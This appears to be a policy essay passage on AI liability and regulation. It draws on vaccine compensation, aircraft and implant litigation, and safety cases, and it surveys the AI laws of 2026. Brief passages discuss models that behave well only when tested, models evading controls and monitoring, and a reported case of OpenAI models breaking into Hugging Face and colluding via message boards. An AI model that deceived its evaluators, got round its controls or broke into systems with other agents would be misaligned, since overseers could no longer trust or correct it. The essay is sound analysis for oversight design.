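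Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage. AI's possible harms are much less familiar, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that testers tend to examine only what they have already imagined. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Approval is therefore better at catching rare failures of a known kind than unpredictable ones.

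With most drugs, the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, and a doctor helps weigh the two. The AI Now Institute stresses that the people affected by AI are often not its users. An employer may buy a hiring system whose mistakes fall on applicants who never agreed to its use. A regulator would have to decide whether savings for the employer justify harm to the applicants, a judgment that drug trials do not normally involve. Applicants may also not know that the system judged them, in which case they can't report its mistakes the way patients report side effects.

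After release, though, an AI regulator could track failures better than the FDA tracks side effects. A drug company doesn't see its patients, and most side effects go unreported. The assistant's developer handles every session and could count both the failures and the total number of sessions. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug monitoring as one model for monitoring AI in use, because in both cases most problems are minor and a few need a rapid response. The comparison is sound if the developer is required to keep and search its logs.

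Approval could also entrench the largest companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a drug's clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small firms can't afford. The institute would ease the requirements for companies with few users. Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. Those fees paid for the staff who ended the drug lag, but the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend the money.

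### Proposals in 2026

Some developers now ask for parts of such a system. OpenAI has called on Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, along with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could see tests that a developer would rather not submit, much as the FDA's files revealed the unpublished antidepressant trials.

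*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The effect of any such law will depend on what happens when safety tests are inconclusive. If a model can go on sale unless officials prove it unsafe, the law will resemble the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), and officials will often lack the evidence to use their power. If the developer must obtain approval first, uncertainty will keep the model off the market, as it does for drugs.

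The FDA is already working out how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. One idea is to judge a device by its "competency". Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. If competency means passing something like a medical examination, a few hundred questions could show that an assistant usually gives sound advice but would be far too few to reveal a rare lethal answer.

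## What happened when liability rules changed for vaccines, aircraft and implants

Economic models predict that more liability makes producers more careful and victims less careful, and drives some products off the market. These predictions are hard to test because liability rules seldom change for some products but not for similar ones. Three American industries provide some of the best evidence. Congress moved most vaccine injury claims out of the ordinary courts in 1986 and ended most lawsuits against the makers of old light aircraft in 1994. Around 1990, a wave of lawsuits frightened suppliers of materials for medical implants.

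### A presumption for vaccine injuries

Vaccines very rarely cause serious harm, and doctors often can't tell whether a vaccine caused a particular patient's injury. In the early 1980s, many parents sued over brain damage they blamed on DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American makers left the market. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

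Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a no-fault compensation programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and one of up to eight officials called special masters decides it. The claimant has to show that the vaccine probably caused the injury, but not that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless.

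The Vaccine Injury Table makes causation easier to prove for some injuries. It covers 16 vaccines and lists injuries for each, along with the time within which they must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. If an injury fits the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. To rebut that presumption, the government has to prove that something else more likely than not caused the injury, so the burden of persuasion on causation shifts to the government.

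Anyone whose injury isn't on the Table, or began too late to qualify, must prove causation. In *Althen v. HHS* (2005), a federal appeals court held that this requires a medical theory linking the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. The court refused to require support from published medical research, which may not exist for a very rare injury, and said close calls should go to the claimant.

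A presumption like the Table's is reliable if the injury is much more common soon after vaccination than at other times. Suppose 10 people in a million develop a condition in an ordinary week, and 30 in a million develop it in the week after a vaccine. The vaccine caused about 20 of those 30 cases, so the presumption is right two-thirds of the time. If only 12 in a million develop the condition in the week after the vaccine, the presumption is wrong in 10 of the 12 cases.

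### Who gets paid

HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, counts 30,096 petitions from 1988 to 1 August 2026 (*Data & Statistics*, 2026). The programme has compensated 13,310 claimants, dismissed 13,360 petitions and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. Results for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 show that claimants have done better in recent decades.

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
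|---|---|---|
| The government conceded | 4,010 | 27% |
| The two sides settled | 6,506 | 43% |
| A special master or judge found for the claimant | 534 | 4% |
| Dismissed | 3,920 | 26% |

Companies distributed about 5.65 billion doses of the covered vaccines in those years, so the programme compensated about two people per million doses. (HRSA's summary gives about one per million, but its figures work out to about two.) The total includes settlements, in which the government pays without accepting that the vaccine was to blame, so it isn't a count of injuries that vaccines caused.

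Claimants seem to value the presumption. The government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the Table in 2017, and in January 2021 it issued a rule to remove them. Petitions rose from 1,192 in fiscal 2020 to 2,057 in fiscal 2021, then fell to 1,029 after the government dropped the rule. Many people probably hurried to file while they could still use the presumption.

Most claimants fare much worse in a separate federal programme that covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but they need "compelling" medical and scientific evidence of causation. By June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or about 2 percent, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The standard of proof cannot explain the whole difference, since the claims concern different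 products and the agency denied some because claimants had not sent their medical records.

Removing the need to prove fault has not made the vaccine programme quick or cheap. A petition takes two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025. The programme pays claimants' lawyers even in many unsuccessful cases. Lawyers' fees and costs account for about 11 percent of all it has paid out, but they reached 31 percent of payments in fiscal 2025, as awards became smaller and more numerous.

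### Whether vaccine makers lost a reason to improve

A tax of 75 cents a dose funds the awards. The tax stays the same if a company makes its vaccine safer, so the programme itself gives companies no financial reason to do so. Claimants can reject the programme's decision and sue the maker, but the 1986 Act restricts what they can sue for.

The Supreme Court interpreted that restriction in *Bruesewitz*. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old. Officials removed her condition from the Table a month before her parents filed a petition, so her parents had to prove that the vaccine caused it. They lost, then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that a safer design had been available. The Court held, 6–2, that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Makers remain liable for production mistakes and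 inadequate warnings.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, would have let courts decide whether a better design could have avoided the injury. She pointed out that the FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell, not whether its maker could have designed a safer one. She argued that under the majority's reading, nobody would make sure that companies updated their vaccines as science advanced. The majority thought Congress had deliberately left design to regulators and cited the Act's other safeguards. One is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Act required the government to set up (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

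Sotomayor is right about the incentive, but innovation continued. American companies introduced a milder whooping-cough vaccine for infants in 1996, ten years after the Act, although Japan had used one since 1981. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 Act. Clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). The number of trials measures how much companies invested, not whether they made existing vaccines safer.

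The programme's effect on supply is also uncertain. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lawmakers say it "stabilized national vaccine production". The timing is consistent with that claim, since makers were leaving the market before 1986. But the Act covered the whole country at once, so comparing the years before and after can't separate its effect from the effects of changes in prices and government purchasing.

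### Old aircraft and careful pilots

Small planes can fly for decades, and before 1994 American manufacturers could be sued over almost any plane they had ever built. Annual sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. By then, Cessna had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old.

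Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the cutoff to study how people behave when they can no longer sue. A manufacturer can hardly redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in the accident rate when the right to sue disappears must come mainly from owners and pilots.

Accidents became less common. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) puts the fall in the probability of an accident at 13.6 percent. The earlier working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), estimated a fall of about 11 percent, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 accidents a year for every 1,000 planes. The paper compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after the Act, adjusting for differences in age and model.

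In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok checked this result in several ways. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same fall. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect. A direct comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a 15 percent fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Helland and Tabarrok think owners and pilots became more careful because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. To test whether pilots also took more precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have one. In those crashes, pilots of planes over 18 years old were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had a recent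 inspection after the Act than before it.

Some of the fall therefore came from people flying less, which is itself a loss. The evidence on serious accidents is also less certain. In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok found that only minor accidents had become rarer. The estimated decline was nearly 100 percent, which they considered too large to be believable. In the published version, they found a decline in both minor and major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure.

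Pilots can do a lot to prevent a crash, and they may die in one. Someone who asks a pharmacy's AI assistant about a dose can do much less to prevent a wrong answer. The pharmacy is more like the pilot, because it chooses which questions the assistant may answer and whether a pharmacist checks the replies. If only the developer were liable, the pharmacy might stop paying for those checks. The study can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had led Cessna to build safer planes, because it compares planes whose design was already fixed.

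*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) suggests that liability can reduce safety by keeping old products in use. It estimates that aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent. The fleet grew older, which the paper estimates raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability is unlikely to explain the entire fall in sales, since fuel prices and interest rates also rose sharply around 1980. But the same thing could happen with AI if developers delayed a safer model for fear of lawsuits and users stayed with an older one.

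### Five cents of plastic

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Surgeons liked its product until the implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all of them.

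DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. For most of them, the business was too small to justify the risk.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to those for other devices. American companies reduced their patenting more than foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This difference supports the view that the shortage of materials caused the decline. DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their patenting of new polymers.

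In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat that comparison as illustrative. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

Although the claimants had the burden of proof throughout, DuPont left the market because a company has to pay its lawyers even if it always wins. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where a few large suppliers serve many small companies that might go bankrupt after a serious failure. A model developer that earned little from a medical start-up might refuse to serve it.

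However, DuPont's polymer was an ordinary industrial material, and DuPont did not choose to use it in jaw implants. An AI developer trains and can test the behaviour that causes the harm. A company that rents out computing power is closer to DuPont's position, so the implant evidence supports protecting that company more than protecting the developer.

### When lawsuits lead to safer products

Other studies suggest that liability does not generally suppress innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) examined large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend a larger share of their revenue on research. The relationship reversed only where liability costs were very high. Companies can respond to liability by inventing safer products as well as by abandoning dangerous ones. But the study compared companies at about the same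 time, and the pattern may arise because companies that do a lot of research sell riskier products.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it became about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. These lawsuits took about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the companies' other products were not affected. Of the problems reported with devices the companies introduced during and after the lawsuits, a smaller share involved injury or death.

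Part of the delay may come from the rules of evidence. A new design can suggest that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. A similar worry could lead an AI developer to postpone fixing a model that has already hurt someone.

In the same study, Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports about problems with medical devices substantially affected how likely companies were to be sued. The FDA normally publishes these reports, but from 1999 to 2019 it kept millions of them, covering about 100 types of device, in a database that the public could not see. Lawyers probably look for potential cases in the public reports. If so, companies have a reason to keep problems out of public view, even where the law requires them to tell a regulator.

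Researchers can't tell from accident rates, patents or product applications whether liability made companies keep better records or build more predictable products. A company that responded to lawsuits by testing more might file as many patents as one that responded by deleting its test reports. Researchers would need to compare companies' internal records from before and after a change in the law. Those records are hard to obtain, and a company that expects a lawsuit may write less down.

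### A table of AI injuries

Legislators could copy the vaccine programme by listing injuries that the law presumes an AI system caused. An entry might read "poisoning within 24 hours of an AI assistant recommending a dose above the safe maximum". The presumption would nearly always be right, because few people who take a dangerous dose just after an assistant recommends it would have taken it anyway. The claimant would not have to show that the developer was careless or that a better design existed.

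The claimant would have to prove what the assistant said. Vaccinations are entered in medical records, but both the user and the developer may have deleted the conversation. The scheme would therefore have to require developers to keep conversations for as long as people can file claims, with some protection for privacy. It could also presume that the assistant gave the alleged advice if the developer had failed to keep the record.

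A tax on each session could pay for the awards. The average vaccine award in fiscal 2025 was about $138,000. If an assistant failed once in 10 million sessions, a tax of at most 1.4 cents a session would fund awards of that size, even if every failure injured someone. A flat tax would have the same weakness as the vaccine programme's, because developers would pay the same rate however often their assistants failed. If the tax depended on each developer's own failure rate, one whose assistant failed ten times as often would pay 14 cents a session and have a strong reason to improve. It would also have a reason to hide failures, so somebody independent would have to count them.

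The fund could not cover a catastrophe, because a single disaster at an AI company could cost far more than the $5.6 billion the vaccine programme has paid in 38 years.

No-fault compensation would also reveal less about developers. Vaccine claimants file petitions against the government and argue about causation, so the manufacturer's internal test results seldom matter. If AI claimants gave up the right to sue in return for an award, a developer that had ignored warnings could keep those warnings secret. Congress paired vaccine compensation with a national reporting system, and an AI scheme would need something similar. Even that system depends on people choosing to report. In October 2026 the government announced that it would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

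Some claims would be false. A user could coax an assistant into recommending a dangerous dose and then claim to have followed the advice, whereas nobody can have a genuine allergic reaction to a vaccine at will. A full transcript would expose many of these attempts.

Harms that are common even without AI would be much harder to list. If long conversations with a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 20 percent, there would be 12 suicides among heavy users for every 10 expected, and only two of the 12 would be due to the chatbot. If the table listed suicide, five of every six awards would go to families whose loss the chatbot had not caused. If it didn't, most families would have to prove causation, and many with valid claims would fail.

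Whoever controls the list controls who gets paid, and the vaccine table is now under political pressure. A petition asks the government to add hundreds of injuries to it, but in May 2026 a group of law and public health scholars objected that the petition doesn't show that vaccines cause them (George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026)). Axios reports that Kennedy, the health secretary, wants the programme to compensate children with autism, and that this could bankrupt it. A large body of research has found no link between vaccines and autism. If AI harms were compensated from a similar list, AI companies would have just as strong a reason to lobby to keep it short.

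A table is least useful for unpredictable failures, because officials can only list injuries they already know about. Vaccines change slowly, so researchers can study the same product for years before deciding what to add. But an AI developer may replace its model several times before anyone recognises a new kind of harm, so entries would have to describe dangerous behaviour in general terms instead of naming particular models.

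The *Althen* test could help people whose injuries were not on the list. A claimant would need a plausible account of how the AI's answer could lead to the injury, a transcript showing the sequence of events, and evidence that the injury followed soon enough. She would not have to explain why the model gave that answer, which even its developer may not know.

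## Safety cases: the operator must argue that the system is safe enough

A compensation scheme can pay people hurt by an AI system without anyone asking the developer why it thought the system was safe. In several dangerous industries, a company must explain why it thinks its system is safe before it may operate, and this explanation is called a safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the level of safety the developer claims, such as a maximum failure rate. The evidence includes test results, calculations and outside reviews. The argument explains why this evidence shows that the system meets the objective, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the developer has both the burden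 of production and the burden of persuasion. Test results without an argument do not meet these burdens, and neither does evidence that the developer followed a list of good practices.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), concluded that the gas probably came from a pump under maintenance. The night shift started the pump without knowing that workers had removed a safety valve and fitted a metal plate over the opening. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before without noticing how poorly the crew kept track of unfinished maintenance.

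British offshore law at the time consisted largely of detailed rules, and inspectors checked whether operators followed them. Cullen wanted operators to work out for themselves what could go wrong on their platforms. On his recommendation, regulations introduced in 1992 required every operator to submit a safety case. A platform may not operate until the regulator, originally the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has accepted its case. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators must also approve safety cases before licensing some nuclear plants and railway operators.

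Operators argue from a platform's design because they cannot test it with thousands of real fires. For example, automatic valves might cut off the gas and leave only enough to burn for half an hour, while the walls of the crew's refuge can withstand fire for two hours. Engineers can calculate both figures, and regular checks can show whether the valves still close. The regulator can then accept, without statistics on real fires, that the refuge would protect the crew.

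### As low as reasonably practicable

British operators must also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit of removing it.

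ALARP is stricter than the economic test described earlier. If a precaution would prevent £1 million of expected harm, the economic test requires an operator to spend up to £1 million on it. The law doesn't fix the multiple at which a cost becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, but if it were three, ALARP would require the operator to spend up to £3 million.

ALARP also affects the burden of proof. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a prosecuted employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas criminal law usually requires the prosecution to prove every part of its case. An AI developer under the same duty would have a strong reason to record which precautions it considered, what each would have cost and why it rejected some of them.

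### A short safety case for the pharmacy's assistant

Suppose the pharmacy's AI assistant handles a million sessions a day. Its developer wants to show that it gives customers a dangerous dose less than once in 10 million sessions. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million sessions without a failure. The developer instead adds a checker, an ordinary program that compares every dose with a table of safe maximums and blocks any answer containing a dose above the maximum.

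| Part of the case | What the developer claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case covers adults, listed medicines, and the current versions of the assistant and checker | Version records and a block on questions about other medicines |
| Objective | Fewer than one dangerous dose in 10 million sessions reaches a customer | A limit agreed with the regulator |
| Exposure | At most one session in 10 concerns a dose | Counts from the logs |
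| Assistant | It writes a dangerous dose in at most one dose session in 1,000 | 3,000 test sessions without a failure |
| Checker | It misses at most one dangerous dose in 1,000 | 3,000 planted errors, all blocked |
| Monitoring | Staff would soon notice if the assistant or checker did much worse | Pharmacists review 1,000 random dose answers a day |

Multiplying one in 10 by one in 1,000 and again by one in 1,000 gives one in 10 million. The developer has supported its claim with 6,000 tests instead of 30 million sessions, though its confidence is somewhat lower because either of the two test results could be misleading.

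The claim about the checker is the weakest because it assumes that the checker catches the assistant's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones. The testers may have planted answers such as "take 20 tablets", whereas the assistant sometimes writes "finish the packet", which contains no number to compare with the table. If the checker missed half of the real mistakes, a dangerous dose would reach a customer once in 20,000 sessions, or 50 times a day, which is 500 times the claimed rate.

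The pharmacists would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer within a week, but by then about 350 would have reached customers. If the developer's claim were true, the pharmacists would find one only about once in three years. Their reviews can therefore reveal a serious error in the safety case fairly quickly, but they can't confirm the claimed rate.

A better design would remove the need for the weak claim by letting the assistant show only dosage instructions that pharmacists had written in advance. The assistant could not invent a dose, but it might still show the instructions for the wrong medicine, so the developer would need evidence about that instead. Unlike a count of clean sessions, the safety case shows a reviewer which claim most needs work.

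### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed for the Ministry of Defence the year before the aircraft was lost. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official investigation, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was "safe anyway". BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without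 checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a system that has run for a year without complaints. The absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety if users can't recognise the failures, and a developer who starts a safety case believing that the system works is unlikely to look for them.

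Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. Leveson wants engineers to look for ways it could become dangerous.

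There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this but report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners know the method well, but many earn their living from it. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect in 1993. This is weak evidence, because even if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would be a 27 percent chance of 33 years without one. Operators also fitted better valves and changed their maintenance procedures in those years, so even a longer record could not isolate the effect of safety cases.

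### Reviewers, doubts and expiry dates

The Nimrod's adviser was independent only in name, so a reviewer must also have the time, knowledge and willingness to reject the case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, and compares this to putting the AI system on trial. This would address Leveson's criticism, because someone would have the job of finding the "finish the packet" answers. The opposing team would need access to the model and its logs, or it would lack evidence, just as an injured claimant does.

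Developers can also record their doubts. Engineers use the word *defeater* for a reason why a claim might be false. The pharmacy's safety case should list doses without numbers as a defeater, along with any tests the developer ran in response. The regulator would see from an unanswered defeater where the evidence is weak. A court would also see that the developer knew of the danger, so lawyers may advise against recording it. A regulator can counter that advice by rejecting any safety case that lists no doubts.

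A safety case also has to change with the system. Offshore operators must review theirs at least every five years and get approval for major changes. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. Buhl and colleagues' example case leaves a margin for about a year of improvements in how people prompt a model and connect it to other software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors monitor the system continuously and withdraw its certification if new evidence undermines the argument.

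### Three founding proposals for AI

Three papers from 2024 set out how safety cases could work for the most capable AI models. They are mainly about catastrophes, but the method also applies to smaller harms.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to concentrate on the burden of proof. Under its proposal, a regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons create a major threat to global security. Developers would submit evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. They would also have to show good security, a sound safety culture and plans for emergencies.

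Evidence about a model's internal workings matters because the model could behave well only when it detects a test. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving developers perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which researchers have trained to deceive. All the models would give the same answers in the test, so developers would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internal activity. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, they knew of no research on models' internal mechanisms that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

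The numerical limits are the least convincing part of the proposal. The proposal cites the American requirement that a nuclear reactor be designed to suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for the steps by which a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could report a risk of 1 in 100,000, but that estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement.

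Clymer and colleagues describe how to build the argument. The developer defines the whole system and where it will operate, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about users and security. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the danger from each, and finally considers how the parts might cause harm together. The last step matters because AI agents can work together. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), staff revealed that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had collaborated through message boards.

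The developer can support its claims with four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions | Testers may fail to find its full abilities |
| Control | Restrictions and monitoring would stop the model | The model or its users may find a way round them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably won't | Rare inputs may trigger behaviour that no test revealed |
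| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model safe | Someone has to show that the advisers are trustworthy |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that an upcoming model had reached a critical threshold and might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company paused some internal work until it could install stronger security. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of such attacks, so it needed an argument from control.

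Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments for how practical they were, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would work for much more powerful models. None received full marks on all three.

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules. A rule that requires a particular test is easy to enforce, and outsiders can see whether a developer ran the test. But the rule may become outdated, and it gives developers no reason to invent a better test. A safety case makes the developer, which knows most about the system, responsible for finding adequate methods. The regulator then has to judge a long technical argument and may depend on the industry to understand it. Fixed rules seem better for known dangers with reliable tests, such as wrong doses of common medicines. Safety cases are more useful where nobody can yet write an adequate rule.

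### What developers publish

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. They also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a particular model. Buhl and colleagues explain that a framework is a policy for the whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In a safety case, the developer must show both that the model complies with the framework and that complying with it keeps the risk acceptable.

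Some companies have gone further. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) provides for safety case reviews when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. The report came close to being a safety case because it had a defined scope, an argument and an outside review by the evaluation group METR. But Anthropic chose what to argue and decided for itself whether the argument was good enough.

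Published system cards usually contain much more evidence than argument. They may report that a model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests without explaining why the remaining 1 percent is acceptable. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that companies' risk reports underestimate threats and leave out important information. This is an advocate's blog post, but there is a real weakness in having developers write reports that no one has the power to reject.

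### Where the burden lies in December 2026

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the day they release a new model, but nobody has to approve the assessment. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

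The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. A company can violate the law by failing to follow its framework, so detailed promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The law does help with records. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

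SB 53 shifts the burden of persuasion to developers only when they are accused of punishing employees for reporting dangers, not when they release a model. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

Most of the failures discussed so far would fall outside the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that gives ten people dangerous advice every day in separate conversations doesn't meet that definition. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that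 greatly increased catastrophic risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill, now wants California to require monitoring for such incidents during development.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the act uses the same size thresholds and much of the same language as California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Injured people can't sue under the act. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

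The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report before release. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. Developers don't have to wait for approval, but the European Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers therefore carry the burden of production, while the Commission has to justify intervening.

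The code also requires each developer to decide which of its people are responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Clear responsibilities would help an investigator find out who received a warning and who decided to continue.

In the United States, federal arrangements are voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 created a 30-day period for the government to review new models before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to block them. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes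 its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

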